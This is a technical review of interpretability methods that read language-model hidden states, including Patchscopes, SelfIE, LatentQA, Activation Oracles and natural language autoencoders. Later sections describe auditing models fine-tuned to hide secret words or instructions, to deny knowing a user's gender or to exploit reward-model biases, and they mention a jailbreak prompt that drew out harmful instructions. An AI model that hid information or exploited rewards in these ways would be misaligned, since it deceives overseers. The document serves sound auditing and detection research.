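### Why late injection fails

Ghandeharioun and colleagues found that attribute extraction worked best when the source and injection layers were both in the early or middle part of the model. Late injection does worse partly because the layers below the injection point still contain the placeholder's original content.

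Suppose a researcher overwrites the placeholder "x" after layer 7. The model has already computed the keys and values for "x" at layers 1 to 7, so only those from layer 8 up reflect the injected state. If the placeholder is the last token of the prompt, the original keys and values don't affect the first new token, because the model predicts it directly from the injected state. But when the model processes each new token, that token can still attend to the letter "x" in the first seven layers. Injecting at a higher layer increases the number of layers where this happens.

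Ghandeharioun and colleagues use the term placeholder contamination for cases where the model describes the placeholder instead of the patched hidden state. When they patched states for "Paris Hilton" into Vicuna 13B, the model described a type of pasta at layer 1, a hotel company at layers 2 to 4, and a socialite and television personality at layers 5 and 6. From layer 7 on, it described the placeholder, and at layer 10 it wrote "x is a placeholder". The hidden state presumably still contained information about Paris Hilton at layer 7. The team moved the source and injection layers up together, so a failure of the reading prompt could be mistaken for a change in the subject model. Contamination may also explain why the overlap with Wikipedia declined after layer 5.

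Other placeholders might interfere less, and the team suggests patching several layers or tokens at once. A simpler solution is to inject the hidden state at an early layer, regardless of which layer it came from, as SelfIE does.

### SelfIE and the relevancy score

SelfIE puts the placeholder in the user's message and begins the model's reply with "Sure, I'll summarize your message:". Chen and colleagues repeat the placeholder five times and replace all five hidden states with the one they want to read. They inject at layer 3 of Llama-2-70B-Chat, which has 80 layers. In their tests, injecting below layer 20 generally gave higher accuracy. They suggest that information injected too late can't reach the last token in time to affect the answer. This problem is separate from contamination, though both could lower accuracy at the same layers.

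The team checked the readings against known facts using TextWorld, which generates text-based games. Each sample describes some rooms and actions, and at the end an object is in one of two states, such as a door that is open or closed. The team copied the hidden state at the object's last mention and asked the reading model to choose between the object's two possible states. Across 3,400 samples, accuracy ranged from 60% to 80% and was higher when the hidden state came from a later layer. A probe trained on 100 samples did about as well. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time, so the readings contain information about the object, but a single reading is often wrong.

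Some errors occur because the reading model doesn't follow the prompt. The 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 gave an answer other than the two options 27% of the time, compared with 4% for the 70-billion-parameter version. When those answers were excluded, the smaller models were about as accurate as the large one. A low score can therefore mean that the reading model didn't follow the instructions, even if the hidden state contained the answer.

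A model that has started a description tends to keep going, and the later words may have little to do with the hidden state. Chen and colleagues give the example "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction". The state might contain only Mount Everest, and the model might have added the rest because it often follows in ordinary text. Their relevancy score compares the probability of each word $t_j$ with and without the injected state $h$, given the same prompt $I$ and the same preceding words:

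$$r_j = P(t_j \mid I, t_{<j}, h) - P(t_j \mid I, t_{<j})$$

Suppose "Mount" has a probability of 0.40 with the injection and 0.01 without it. Its score is the difference, 0.39. If "attraction" has probabilities of 0.90 and 0.88, its score is 0.02, so the model probably predicted it from the preceding words.

The score can miss words that the hidden state specifies, because it takes the preceding words as given. After "Mount", "Everest" is likely even without the injection, so it could get a low score although the hidden state may well specify Everest. A high score shows only that the injection made a word more likely, not that the word is accurate. Almost any vector might change the model's wording, so a stronger comparison would inject a state from unrelated text instead of leaving the placeholder alone.

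Most of SelfIE's published readings have no known right answer. For example, SelfIE reads hidden states from a prompt that used a row of exclamation marks to get harmful instructions out of the model. Readings from the early layers were about urgency, and those from later layers were about a user in crisis. These readings plausibly explain why the attack worked, but a model asked to summarise something would tend to produce plausible explanations whether or not they were correct.

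An editing experiment is better evidence that the readings reflect something the model uses. Chen and colleagues prompted the model to value humans above aliens, and it did so in all 100 test answers. They used SelfIE readings to choose a hidden state to change and a target state whose reading was about equality, then trained layer 6 to turn the first into the second. Afterwards, the model treated humans and aliens as equals in 96 of the 100 answers. When the team chose the two states at random, it did so in only one.

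### Reading one model with another

The reading model can be larger than the subject model, which might give better descriptions. However, two models generally represent the same concept with different vectors, which may also differ in their number of dimensions. Ghandeharioun and colleagues therefore trained a mapping $f(h) = Ah + b$ for each pair of layers and left both models unchanged.

Patchscopes patches hidden states from Vicuna 7B into the larger Vicuna 13B. In the next-token test, the larger model's top token matched the smaller model's prediction about 70% of the time at the best combination of layers, and up to 80% for a similar pair of Pythia models. Injecting at an early layer of the larger model worked best. Vicuna 13B also generally described Vicuna 7B's hidden states for names better than Vicuna 7B did, for both popular and obscure subjects. Using the larger model for these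 descriptions didn't work as well for Pythia, whose smaller model was already better at the task than the larger one.

All of these pairs come from the same family. Li and colleagues tried using Ministral 8B to read hidden states from Llama 3.1 8B, also with a trained mapping. Accuracy averaged about 8% over the six attribute tasks, compared with 12% when Llama read its own states under the same conditions. Both figures are too low to show much about how changing families affects accuracy. In the published examples, Ministral's answers were often fluent but wrong. A hidden state that should have led to Apple produced a history of the National Cash Register Company. Li and colleagues say better training might help.

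More recent work on reading hidden states across model families also trains the reading model. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) uses a shared decoder with a separate adapter for each subject model, and can read states from Llama, Gemma, Yi and Qwen models.

### What a successful reading proves

When a Patchscope gives the right answer, it shows that a model can get the answer from the hidden state with the help of the layers above the injection, but not that the hidden state itself contained the answer. If a state from "United States" leads the reading model to write "New York City", the state may have encoded only the country, and the reading model may have supplied its largest city.

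Some of Ghandeharioun and colleagues' examples show how much the reading model can add. Given states from the first two layers of Vicuna 13B, it described Johnson & Johnson, the pharmaceutical company, for "Dwayne Johnson" and Victoria's Secret, the lingerie company, for "Queen Victoria". At that depth the last token had probably picked up little from the word before it, so the reading model completed "Johnson" and "Victoria" as familiar company names. Someone who didn't know the source text might wrongly conclude that the subject model's hidden states represented those companies.

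As with a probe, a correct reading doesn't prove that the subject model used the information. The description comes from a separate run that leaves the original run unchanged. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026), which counts Patchscopes among the methods that need no training, notes more generally that such readouts are observational and don't establish causal mechanisms by themselves.

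Failure is also hard to interpret. Attribute extraction got worse for states from late source layers, and Ghandeharioun and colleagues suggest that those states have shifted towards predicting the next token. The attribute may still be in the state, in a form that the reading prompt doesn't extract.

### Untrained and trained readers in 2026

Models trained to read hidden states now do far better than untrained ones on direct questions. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds on 1,560 short texts, including news, scientific writing and chat messages. Each model received the hidden state of a text's last token and answered one question about the main idea and one about a detail. The table gives the average scores, where 1 is perfect. LatentQA and Activation Oracles are models fine-tuned to answer questions about hidden states.

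| Method | Trained to read | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-Small-24B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patchscopes | No | 0.027 | 0.017 |
| SelfIE | No | 0.120 | 0.044 |
| Activation Oracle | Yes | 0.423 | 0.496 |
| LatentQA | Yes | 0.475 | 0.516 |

The trained models had an advantage because their training prepared them for exactly this kind of question. The original Patchscopes prompts gave examples to imitate or a phrase to complete, and most concerned a single name. Karvonen and colleagues found that untrained models did little better than chance when asked yes-or-no questions about hidden states, which they attribute more to the prompt's format than to a basic inability.

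Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, provide good evidence for that explanation. They left the language model frozen and trained only a small adapter that transforms each vector before injection:

$$f(h) = \alpha h + b$$

Here $\alpha$ is a single number and $b$ is a vector that doesn't change with the input. The test vectors came from prompts of the form "Tell me about [topic]", as in Lindsey's experiments. Without training, the model's description matched the right topic best only 1.3% of the time, even though the team tried six injection strengths for each vector. The adapter raised this to 79%, and a more flexible adapter that multiplies $h$ by a full matrix reached 94%.

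The simple adapter can't add information about a particular topic, because $b$ is always the same and $\alpha$ only changes the vector's length. The information must already have been in the vector, and the frozen model must already have been able to put it into words. The untrained method lacked a suitable way to present it. Pepper and colleagues also note that untrained reading is very sensitive to injection strength, and that the range that works is usually narrow and differs between vectors.

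The size of the gap depends on the task. Pepper and colleagues also had the model describe sparse autoencoder features, then checked how often text written from each description activated the feature. On one set of features, the success rate was 36% for untrained reading and 59% for the best simple adapter.

Some larger tools also still use untrained reading. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes the Activation Difference Lens, which applies Patchscopes, the logit lens and steering to the difference between a model's hidden states before and after fine-tuning. Karvonen and colleagues gave an auditing agent either this tool or an Activation Oracle and asked it to work out what the fine-tuning had taught the model, such as giving risky financial advice. The agent averaged 2 out of 5 with either tool, where 2 means identifying the subject of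 the training. The Activation Difference Lens needed about 100 trial runs to find a good steering strength, whereas the Activation Oracle needed no tuning for the task.

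## Writing hidden states into a trained reading model

Without fine-tuning, a reading model has to interpret a hidden state in a position where it normally processes an ordinary token. Fine-tuning trains the model on such inputs, but its developers still have to choose which layer to take the vector from, which layer to inject it into, whether to add it to the placeholder's state or replace that state with it, and how strongly to inject it. These choices interact, because a strength that suits one injection layer can be far too weak or too strong at another.

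### A middle layer's state at the bottom of the reader

*LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2026) fine-tuned a copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct to answer questions about the original model's hidden states. The copy's prompt starts with dummy tokens, one for each hidden state, and ends with the question. During the forward pass, the original model's hidden states replace those of the dummy tokens.

To choose the layers, the team trained a reader for each of 25 combinations and measured its loss on new questions. A lower loss means the reader assigned a higher probability to the correct answers. The model has 32 layers, numbered here from zero.

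| Injection layer | States from layer 0 | Layer 7 | Layer 15 | Layer 22 | Layer 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.165 | 1.114 | 1.013 | 1.039 | 1.067 |
| 7 | 1.277 | 1.024 | 1.017 | 1.049 | 1.084 |
| 15 | 1.374 | 1.119 | 1.076 | 1.102 | 1.129 |
| 22 | 1.435 | 1.222 | 1.171 | 1.168 | 1.176 |
| 30 | 1.564 | 1.311 | 1.269 | 1.268 | 1.261 |

The best reader used states from layer 15, injected at layer 0. Moving the injection to layer 30 raised the loss by 0.256, so the reader assigned each token of the correct answer about 23% less probability on average. The source layer mattered less. With injection at layer 0, every source layer from 7 upwards gave a loss within about 0.1 of the best.

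Injecting a state from layer 15 back at layer 15 gave a loss of 1.076, worse than injecting it at layer 0 or 7, even though the layers above 15 normally receive such states. Matching the two layers raised the loss even more at higher layers. Pan and colleagues explain that injecting at the bottom gives the reading model as many layers as possible to process the state, and that training teaches it to handle the mismatch between layers.

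The reading model also needs the layers after the injection to carry the information through attention to the question and answer tokens. Injecting at an early layer also limits contamination from the placeholder tokens. SelfIE, which does not train the reading model, also injects early, at layer 3 of 80.

States from layer 7 were an exception, since they did better when injected at layer 7 than at layer 0. For states from layer 15, the gap between those two injection layers was only 0.004, which could easily be chance. The sweep is good evidence for injecting at a low layer, but it tested no layers between 0 and 7, so it can't show exactly how low the layer should be.

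### The Activation Oracle rule

Karvonen and colleagues inject after the second layer. An oracle's prompt gives the source layer's number ("Layer 18:"), then one question mark as a placeholder for each vector, then the question about them. In the open-weight models, the hidden state $h$ of each placeholder becomes

$$h' = h + \|h\|\,\frac{v}{\|v\|}$$

where $v$ is the vector from the subject model. This is norm matching, so $v$ keeps its direction but becomes as long as the state it joins.

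Suppose the placeholder's state is $h = (3, 4, 0)$, which has length 5, and the subject model's state is $v = (60, 0, 80)$, which has length 100. Dividing $v$ by 100 gives (0.6, 0, 0.8), and multiplying by 5 gives (3, 0, 4). Adding this to $h$ gives the new state, $h' = (6, 4, 4)$. The sum of two vectors of equal length points halfway between them, so $h'$ is about 34 degrees from each. Without the rescaling, the sum would be (63, 4, 80), which is within 3 degrees of $v$ and about 20 times as long as $h$, so the reading model's next layers could hardly change its direction.

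Keeping the placeholder's state $h$ probably does little harm, even though a question mark contributes nothing useful. The placeholders come before the question, so $h$ doesn't depend on the question. It doesn't depend on the injected vectors either, because they enter only after $h$ has been computed. For a given layer number and position in the row, $h$ is therefore the same every time, and the reader can learn to treat it as a fixed offset.

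### The length that norm matching discards

Norm matching discards the original vector's length. In the example, (0.6, 0, 0.8) and (600, 0, 800) would produce the same $h'$.

This matters most when the vector is the difference between two hidden states, such as those of a model before and after fine-tuning. The length of the difference shows how much fine-tuning changed the state, but after norm matching, a large change and a tiny one that is mostly noise reach the reader at the same strength. Norm matching also can't represent "no change", because a zero vector has no direction. An auditor who reads differences should therefore check their lengths separately.

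In return, the reading model can accept vectors of any norm without separate calibration for each kind. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* notes that norms vary considerably between models, token positions and fine-tuned versions. In the comparison with the Activation Difference Lens, the oracles from Karvonen and colleagues could read differences between an original and a fine-tuned model, although they were never trained on difference vectors.

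Sparse autoencoder features can be inputs too. A feature's decoder direction often has length 1, and a vector of that length in the direction of $v$ would turn the $h$ in the example by only 10 degrees. Norm matching scales it to the same strength as any other input. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) trains readers specifically to explain such directions. It adds the norm-matched direction to every token in a chosen span of the prompt and keeps the rest of the prompt the same for all features, so the reader can identify the feature only from its direction. If the feature comes from another model, an adapter first maps its direction into the reader's space.

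### Why the oracles add instead of replace

Karvonen and colleagues began with replacement, as in LatentQA. During training, the hidden states at the placeholders became 20 times as long by the time they reached the injection layer when that was layer 0, and 100,000 times as long when it was layer 1 (the second layer). The growth at layer 1 occurred in every Qwen, Llama and Gemma model they tested. They switched to norm-matched addition to stop the growth.

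They don't say what caused the growth, but replacing the old state may remove a normal restraint on it. If the old state is thrown away, its length doesn't affect later layers, so training doesn't penalize its growth. With norm-matched addition, the old state stays in the sum and also sets the length of the added vector. If the old state were 100,000 times too long, the sum would be far too long as well, and later layers could barely change it. That should hurt the reader's answers, so training would discourage such growth. The team introduced addition and norm matching together, so the result doesn't show whether either would have been enough alone.

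Replacement can still work, as it does in the oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5. This oracle replaces the state at layer 0 with a vector scaled to a constant length, so the length of the old state can't affect the new one. It differs from the other oracles in several ways, including that all its weights were fine-tuned. The open-weight oracles were trained using only small low-rank adapters (LoRA), which adjust each layer's weights without retraining them all.

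### The first layer or the second

Injecting at layer 0 rather than layer 1 made no significant difference to training loss in Qwen3-8B or Gemma-2-9B. In Llama-3.3-70B, training loss was about 10% lower with injection at layer 1. Karvonen and colleagues also compared the two layers on three tasks, using only the Llama model, and found that performance was 1–11% lower with injection at layer 0. They suggest that the choice may not matter for some other models.

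Llama-3.3-70B has 80 layers, so injecting one layer later leaves the reader with only slightly less processing. Something else must make the second layer better. Karvonen and colleagues expected adapters to integrate a vector more easily when it was injected further from the embeddings.

Bauer and colleagues found that the residual stream's direction changes sharply after the first layer. Their more specific hypothesis is that a state from the middle of the subject model may fit in better once the reader has passed that change. This is consistent with the LatentQA sweep, where layer 0 did best, because that sweep didn't include layer 1. Nobody seems to have tested the hypothesis directly, for example by checking whether models with a sharper early change gain more from the later injection.

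### Replacing the embedding in an NLA

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) inject even lower. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues put the vector in place of the placeholder's embedding, before the first layer has run. They scale it to a fixed length $\alpha$:

$$h' = \alpha\,\frac{v}{\|v\|}$$

This also discards the original length, but the new length no longer depends on the reader's own state. In the open models, $\alpha$ is much larger than the norm of a typical embedding. As a rule of thumb, setting $\alpha$ near the 75th percentile of hidden-state norms at the source layer, measured over a large body of text, worked across several of these models. Massive activations affect a percentile less than an average.

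The two rules therefore treat the vector's length in nearly opposite ways. An Activation Oracle rescales the vector to fit the reader's early layers, while an NLA gives it a length typical of the source layer, which is much longer than the vector the reader would normally have at that position.

The NLA team hypothesizes that a large vector passes through the early layers almost unchanged, until it reaches layers whose weights can already read a state from the source layer. The geometry makes this plausible. Suppose an ordinary embedding has length 1 and the first layer adds an update of length 5 at right angles to it. The update turns the embedding by 79 degrees. The same update would turn a vector of length 100 by only 3 degrees. A longer vector doesn't produce a larger update, because the layer rescales its input before using it. The team says it hasn't studied the mechanism carefully.

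This is hard to reconcile with the explanation for LatentQA's low injection layer. Pan and colleagues think the early layers help by processing the state, whereas the NLA hypothesis is that a strong injection keeps those layers from changing it much. Both could be partly right, because even if the early layers barely change the vector, attention can already carry information from it to other tokens. Injecting vectors of several lengths at several low layers would help distinguish the two explanations.

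To find a good $\alpha$, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained readers at different strengths, once with the correct description for each vector and once with randomised descriptions. If the reader can't extract anything from the vector, the correct descriptions are no easier to learn than the random ones. They chose the strength with the largest gap in final loss between the two conditions. They call this measure imperfect because a larger injection can also shift the loss before training starts. They describe the reader as "meaningfully sensitive" to $\alpha$, and they did not retune it for the later reinforcement learning stage. In informal trials, passing the vector through a learned matrix and offset before injection did slightly better than using a fixed scale, and they weakly recommend this for future NLAs.

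In Bauer and colleagues' experiments on Qwen3-8B, every run that used NLA-style injection performed significantly worse than runs that used the Activation Oracle rule. They did not run a formal comparison, and they were training question-answering oracles, so the result may not apply to NLAs. A poorly chosen $\alpha$ could also explain it. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses the NLA recipe for its baseline on the same model, with layer 24 as the source, so the recipe is at least usable there. It is unclear which injection rule would work better for an NLA on that model.

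### Turning up the strength

The oracle rule can take a strength setting as well. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, write it as

$$h' = h + s\,\|h\|\,\frac{v}{\|v\|}$$

with $s = 1$ as the default. If $v$ is perpendicular to $h$, the sum points 45 degrees away from $v$ at $s = 1$ and 27 degrees away at $s = 2$. A higher strength therefore gives the reader a state that looks more like the subject model's and less like a question mark.

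Bauer and colleagues doubled the strength as their last improvement to the oracle recipe. Overall performance rose only slightly, but their hallucination score, which is higher when the oracle makes fewer false claims, rose from 79% to 85%. They therefore recommend choosing the strength carefully.

They suggest that language models tend to give all tokens roughly equal weight and rarely depend on a single one, so a longer vector may help counteract this. Length alone probably can't do this, because each layer rescales a hidden state before computing its keys and values. The change in direction seems a more likely cause. A longer state's direction is also harder for later layers to change, as in the NLA hypothesis, so the subject model's information may persist through more of the reading model's layers.

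If depending on one token is a problem, a developer could spread the information over several. *SAEVerbalizer* does this by adding the same direction across a span of tokens. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* uses a trained adapter to convert one hidden state of 4,096 numbers into 64 vectors of 2,560 numbers each, which enter the reader as if they were token embeddings. The adapter also works when the reader's hidden states are a different size from the subject model's. It can't add information about the particular state, but it lets the reader get that information from 64 positions instead of one. The adapter has to be trained alone, with the reader frozen, before the two are trained together.

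Torrielli and colleagues tested how much strength matters after training by giving four trained oracles the same inputs at five strengths from 0.5 to 1.5. The oracles had to name a secret word that the subject model had been fine-tuned to hint at but never say. The most common of the five answers was right about as often as the single answer at $s = 1$ (41.8% and 41.4% on Qwen3-8B). On three of the four oracles, answers that stayed the same across strengths were more likely to be correct, but on Gemma-2-9B, stability gave no useful signal. Asking at several strengths takes little compute and can help check answers from some oracles, but five answers are too few to give a precise level of confidence.

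### Which layer to read

The original oracles trained on hidden states from 25%, 50% and 75% depth, with a third of the examples from each. Karvonen and colleagues found similar performance at all three depths on simple classification questions. Performance was also strong at 33% and 66%, which were not in the training data, but much worse at 0% and 10%. Early states may hold less of the relevant information, and they are also unlike the states the oracle was trained on.

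States from 50% depth worked better than those from 75% for questions about secrets that a model had been fine-tuned to hide. The team used 50% for its main tests. However, two of the three secret-keeping tests used Gemma-2-9B, and later results suggest this model is unusual.

Torrielli and colleagues ran the secret-word task with states from every layer of four subject models. All four oracles were trained with the same basic recipe.

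| Subject model | Number of layers | Depths where the word was readable | Best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 42 | 24–50% | 13 (31%) |
| Gemma-3-27B | 62 | 50–95% | 40 (65%) |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 25–89% | 28 (78%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 64 | 58–91% | 51 (80%) |

In Gemma-2-9B, the word became harder to read in the second half of the model, which fits the earlier result that 50% depth beat 75%. The other three models gave their best results well past the midpoint. Choosing the wrong depth can greatly reduce accuracy. On Qwen3.6-27B, the oracle was right 6% of the time at 50% depth and 41% at 75%.

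The sweep used only 100 samples per layer, so the exact best layers are uncertain. The broad regions are more reliable because they cover many neighbouring layers. In each model, the best of the three training depths came within 3 to 5 percentage points of the best layer overall, so trying all three is a reasonable substitute for a full sweep. Picking the best of the three requires some questions with known answers, which an auditor looking for an unknown secret won't have.

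Bauer and colleagues trained oracles on different source layers of Qwen3-8B and tested them on a wider set of tasks. Performance peaked at layer 22, or about 62% depth. Layer 22 scored 0.025 higher than layer 18 on a benchmark where the original recipe scored 0.244 and their full recipe 0.435. They recommend starting at a depth of about 65%, but note that the best choice may differ between models and applications. That advice would clearly fail for Gemma-2-9B, at least for secret words.

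An oracle can read from several layers after one round of training, but reading properly from a new layer with an NLA requires training another NLA. Both halves of an NLA train on hidden states from a single layer, and the half that turns text back into a hidden state is a copy of the subject model cut off at that layer. For Gemma-3-27B, the reinforcement learning stage alone took a day and a half on 16 GPUs.

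That makes it important to choose the right layer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues usually read from two-thirds of the way through the model, but in the Haiku 3.5 model trained to exploit reward-model biases, only the NLA just below the midpoint revealed more than the habits this training produced. They had chosen that layer because earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias there. An auditor without that information might well have trained only the later NLA and concluded that the model had a few odd habits with no common cause.

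### Reading several layers at once

Giving the reading model states from more than one layer reduces the risk of missing information. Bauer and colleagues fed their oracle states from layers 21 to 25 of Qwen3-8B together. This scored a reported 0.05 higher on their benchmark than using layer 22 alone, and helped most on tasks that compare a model before and after fine-tuning. More vectors make the prompt longer and can slow training, and the team says one well-chosen layer provides most of the benefit.

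Adjacent layers hold similar states, so it isn't obvious why five of them should help. Each layer adds something new to the stream, and the oracle may be able to use the differences. It may also benefit from more vectors, whichever layers they come from. Bauer and colleagues found that hallucinations fell roughly in proportion to the number of token positions they supplied. Comparing five layers at one token with one layer at five tokens would help show how much the extra layers contribute.

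Injecting vectors from more token positions doesn't always help. Karvonen and colleagues got better results with the whole prompt than with a single token on most of their tests, but they did noticeably better on the secret-word task with only the token that opens the assistant's turn. On a test about the user's gender, using the last ten tokens instead of the whole prompt raised accuracy from 97% to 99.5%. Extra vectors can presumably lower the reading model's accuracy when the answer is concentrated in one place.

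The table lists the settings that each method uses.

| Method | Source layer | Injection layer | Operation | Length of the injected vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LatentQA | Layer 15 of 32 | Layer 0 | Replace | Its original length |
| Activation Oracles, open-weight models | 25%, 50% and 75% depth in training; 50% in the main tests | Layer 1 (the second layer) | Add | Same as the reader's state |
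| Activation Oracle, Claude Haiku 3.5 | One middle layer | Layer 0 | Replace | A constant |
| Improved Activation Oracle, Qwen3-8B | Layers 21–25 of 36 | Layer 1 | Add | Twice the reader's state |
| NLAs | Usually two-thirds depth | Token embedding | Replace | A constant, near the 75th percentile of source-layer norms in open models |

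## Reading models trained to answer questions

To fine-tune a reading model, researchers need hidden states paired with correct descriptions, but nobody can tell what a hidden state means by looking at its 4,096 numbers. Researchers usually start from text with known properties instead. For example, they run the subject model on a negative film review, copy the hidden states, and train the reading model to answer "yes" when asked whether the review is negative.

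This assumes that the hidden states contain the property. If they don't, training rewards the reading model for guessing. The hidden states may also contain only clues to the property. In a summary of the Activation Oracle research, Anthropic imagines a subject model that has noticed several things about a user without concluding that the user is Irish. A reading model trained to predict demographics might put the clues together itself and report a belief that the subject model never formed.

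### LatentQA and hidden instructions

LatentQA (2024) was the first attempt to train a reading model on open-ended questions. Pan and colleagues combine an instruction with an ordinary request, such as "Imagine you are a pirate. What color is the sky?" The model replies "It be blue, matey". Since the instruction is known, a second language model can write a question about it ("How will the assistant speak?") and the answer ("Like a pirate"). The reading model receives the question along with hidden states from the conversation, and is trained to give that answer.

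If the reading model always received the states of the instruction's tokens, it could answer just by detecting the word "pirate", because the residual stream still carries the token embeddings. Some training examples therefore include only the states of the request. The request "What color is the sky?" doesn't mention pirates, but attention has carried information about the instruction into its states. Other examples use the instruction alone, or the request together with the reply.

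The answer is right only if the model followed the instruction, which it didn't always do. To fix this, the team made the instructions more emphatic and had a more capable model write some of the conversations. The final dataset has 16,732 examples: 4,670 about goals, 3,359 about personas and 8,703 about information given in the prompt.

In the main test, a hidden instruction told Llama-3-8B-Instruct to pretend to be a famous person. The reading model had to identify the person from the hidden states of the user's messages, while GPT-4 read the whole conversation except the instruction. The reading model beat GPT-4 by 18.7 percentage points when all the candidates were scientists and by 2.7 points on an easier, more varied list. However, the person's name was in Llama's prompt, so attention could have carried it into the states, while GPT-4 had to infer it from the conversation. The result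 therefore shows that hidden states can reveal an instruction missing from the transcript, but not that a reading model can find information that never appeared in any text.

The same reading model scored an average of 38.2 points higher than Patchscopes and 32.2 points higher than linear probes on six attribute-extraction tasks. The comparison with linear probes is not fair, because the team took the probe scores from Ghandeharioun and colleagues, who had tested an older model, GPT-J.

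### Three training tasks

Karvonen and colleagues wanted a reading model that could answer questions unlike those in its training data. In December 2025 they released Activation Oracles, which they trained on Pan and colleagues' questions and two other tasks.

| Task | Text given to the subject model | Question | Answer | Training examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | A conversation in which the assistant has instructions to be formal | What is the assistant's tone? | Formal and professional | 64,000 |
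| Classification | "The city of Paris is in Italy." | Is this statement true? | No | 336,000 |
| Context prediction | Any web page or chat | Can you predict the previous 10 tokens that came before this? | The 10 tokens | 600,000 |

The classification examples come from seven existing datasets, which cover properties such as sentiment, verb tense and whether one sentence contradicts another. The states come from varying positions near the end of each text, because using a fixed position made the oracle brittle. In two-thirds of the examples, the oracle receives only one state. With states from the whole text, it could often reconstruct the words and classify those instead.

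In context prediction, the oracle receives one state or a run of neighbouring states and has to produce the tokens just before or just after them. It never has to produce the tokens the states came from, so it can't succeed by repeating its input. The text supplies the answers, so the task needs no labels and developers can make as much training data as they like from any text, much as they do when training language models to predict the next word.

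The full million examples contain about 65 million tokens. Training took 10 hours on one H100 GPU for Qwen3-8B, 12 hours for Gemma-2-9B, and 90 GPU-hours on more powerful H200s for Llama-3.3-70B. Each of these oracles is a copy of the subject model with a small adapter. The training software switches the adapter off to compute the subject model's states and on again to train the oracle, which avoids storing the states. All the training states come from the original model, never from a fine-tuned version.

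### From a secret word to an answer

The main tests use models that other researchers fine-tuned to keep secrets. In the Taboo task, each of 20 versions of Gemma-2-9B gives hints about its own secret word, which doesn't appear in its fine-tuning data.

Suppose the secret word is "tree". The researcher prompts the model with "This is a demand, not a request. What is the word?" and the model replies without revealing it. The researcher copies the hidden states of the prompt's tokens from a layer halfway through the model, injects them into the oracle's prompt and asks "What is the secret word in this text?" The oracle succeeds if it answers "tree".

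Neither prompt contains the word, so the question is slightly misleading. The oracle has to recognise something that fine-tuning put into the subject model's weights and that shows up only in that model's hidden states. The oracle's training contained no examples of this.

The oracle named the word 21% of the time. The best earlier white-box method (one that looks inside the model) used the logit lens and scored 4%. In a second test, Llama-3.3-70B had learned to follow instructions encoded as strings of letters and digits without revealing them. The oracle recovered 59% of these instructions, compared with 52% for another method based on the logit lens. In a third test, Gemma models had learned to tailor their answers to a user of one gender and to deny knowing the user's gender. The oracle was right 97% of the time, more often than the best white-box method.

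Black-box methods, which use only prompts and outputs, were harder to beat. The best one on all three tests started a sentence such as "The secret is" in the user's message and had the model finish it. The oracle matched or beat this method on Taboo and gender, but Anthropic notes that the method did better on the hidden instructions.

The oracle was much easier to use than the earlier white-box methods, some of which needed up to four steps tuned for each test. It needed one question, which the team chose from two versions using separate prompts. But it was wrong about Taboo nearly four times out of five, and it didn't indicate which answers were reliable.

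These scores use the states of the whole prompt, although a single token worked better on Taboo. A reading model trained only on the system-prompt questions scored 4.4% with the whole prompt and 21.6% with only the token that opens the assistant's turn, which matched the full oracle's headline score without the other two training tasks. The team still recommends the whole prompt as the default, because it usually works better and an auditor who doesn't know the secret can't check which choice is better.

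### Reading the difference between two models

An oracle can also help show what fine-tuning changed. The researcher runs the original and fine-tuned models on the same prompt and subtracts one set of states from the other. Most of what the prompt contributed cancels, so the difference should mainly reflect the fine-tuning.

Karvonen and colleagues tried this on six models they had fine-tuned to give bad medical advice, give risky financial advice or recommend dangerous behaviour in extreme sports. The prompt asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. The oracle received the differences at the first ten tokens and answered "Can you describe what is happening in this text?" ten times. An auditing agent based on GPT-5 read the answers, questioned both models and proposed what the fine-tuning had been about. For one of the models trained on risky financial advice, the oracle identified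 the subject even though the prompt was unrelated to finance.

The agent scored 2 out of 5 on average, slightly better than it did with black-box methods. A score of 2 meant that it had identified the subject. To get a 3, it also had to hint that something was wrong with the training or say that the model was misaligned.

The team argues that a score of 2 was close to the maximum. The scoring rules were written for models that misbehave on many kinds of questions, but half of the fine-tuning data was ordinary chat, which kept most of the models well behaved outside the trained subject. Only the Qwen3-8B model trained on financial advice misbehaved more widely, in 18% of its answers to a set of unrelated questions.

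This explains why the agent rarely found general misalignment, but it could probably have scored above 2. The models still gave bad advice on the subject they were trained on. An agent that suspected finance could have asked how to invest some savings, noticed the risky answer and earned a 3 or 4. The low scores may therefore partly reflect how well the agent followed up its leads.

### More data or more kinds of data

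Adding training tasks usually improved results. The team compared the untrained model with oracles trained on one, two or all three tasks, in 12 combinations of model and test. Oracles trained on all three did best in ten combinations and were within the margin of error of the best in the other two. They were also less sensitive to the learning rate. On the gender test, an oracle trained only on system-prompt questions scored 91% at the best learning rate but 65% at the next best, while training on all three tasks gave fairly stable results across most learning rates.

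Each added task also increased the amount of data, so the team ran another comparison on Qwen3-8B. One oracle trained on 400,000 system-prompt and classification examples. A second trained on the same number, but 60% were context prediction examples, leaving 160,000 for the other two tasks. The second did better on most measures despite training on far fewer questions and answers. A third oracle, trained on the full million examples, did best overall.

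More data therefore helps even when the mixture stays the same. The evidence about diversity is less clear because the team added only one task. Context prediction may be a good way to learn to read hidden states, and a different third task might not have helped. For example, when the team trained on descriptions of sparse autoencoder features, the results were too mixed to justify the extra work.

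### Better questions and the model's own text

*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that the first oracles often gave answers too vague to be proved wrong. Bauer and colleagues partly blame the LatentQA questions. Many ask for a detail of a complicated prompt that the hidden states may not contain, so the oracle learns to guess or to say something generic. The questions also concern instructions in a prompt, whereas researchers usually want to know about the model's own reasoning.

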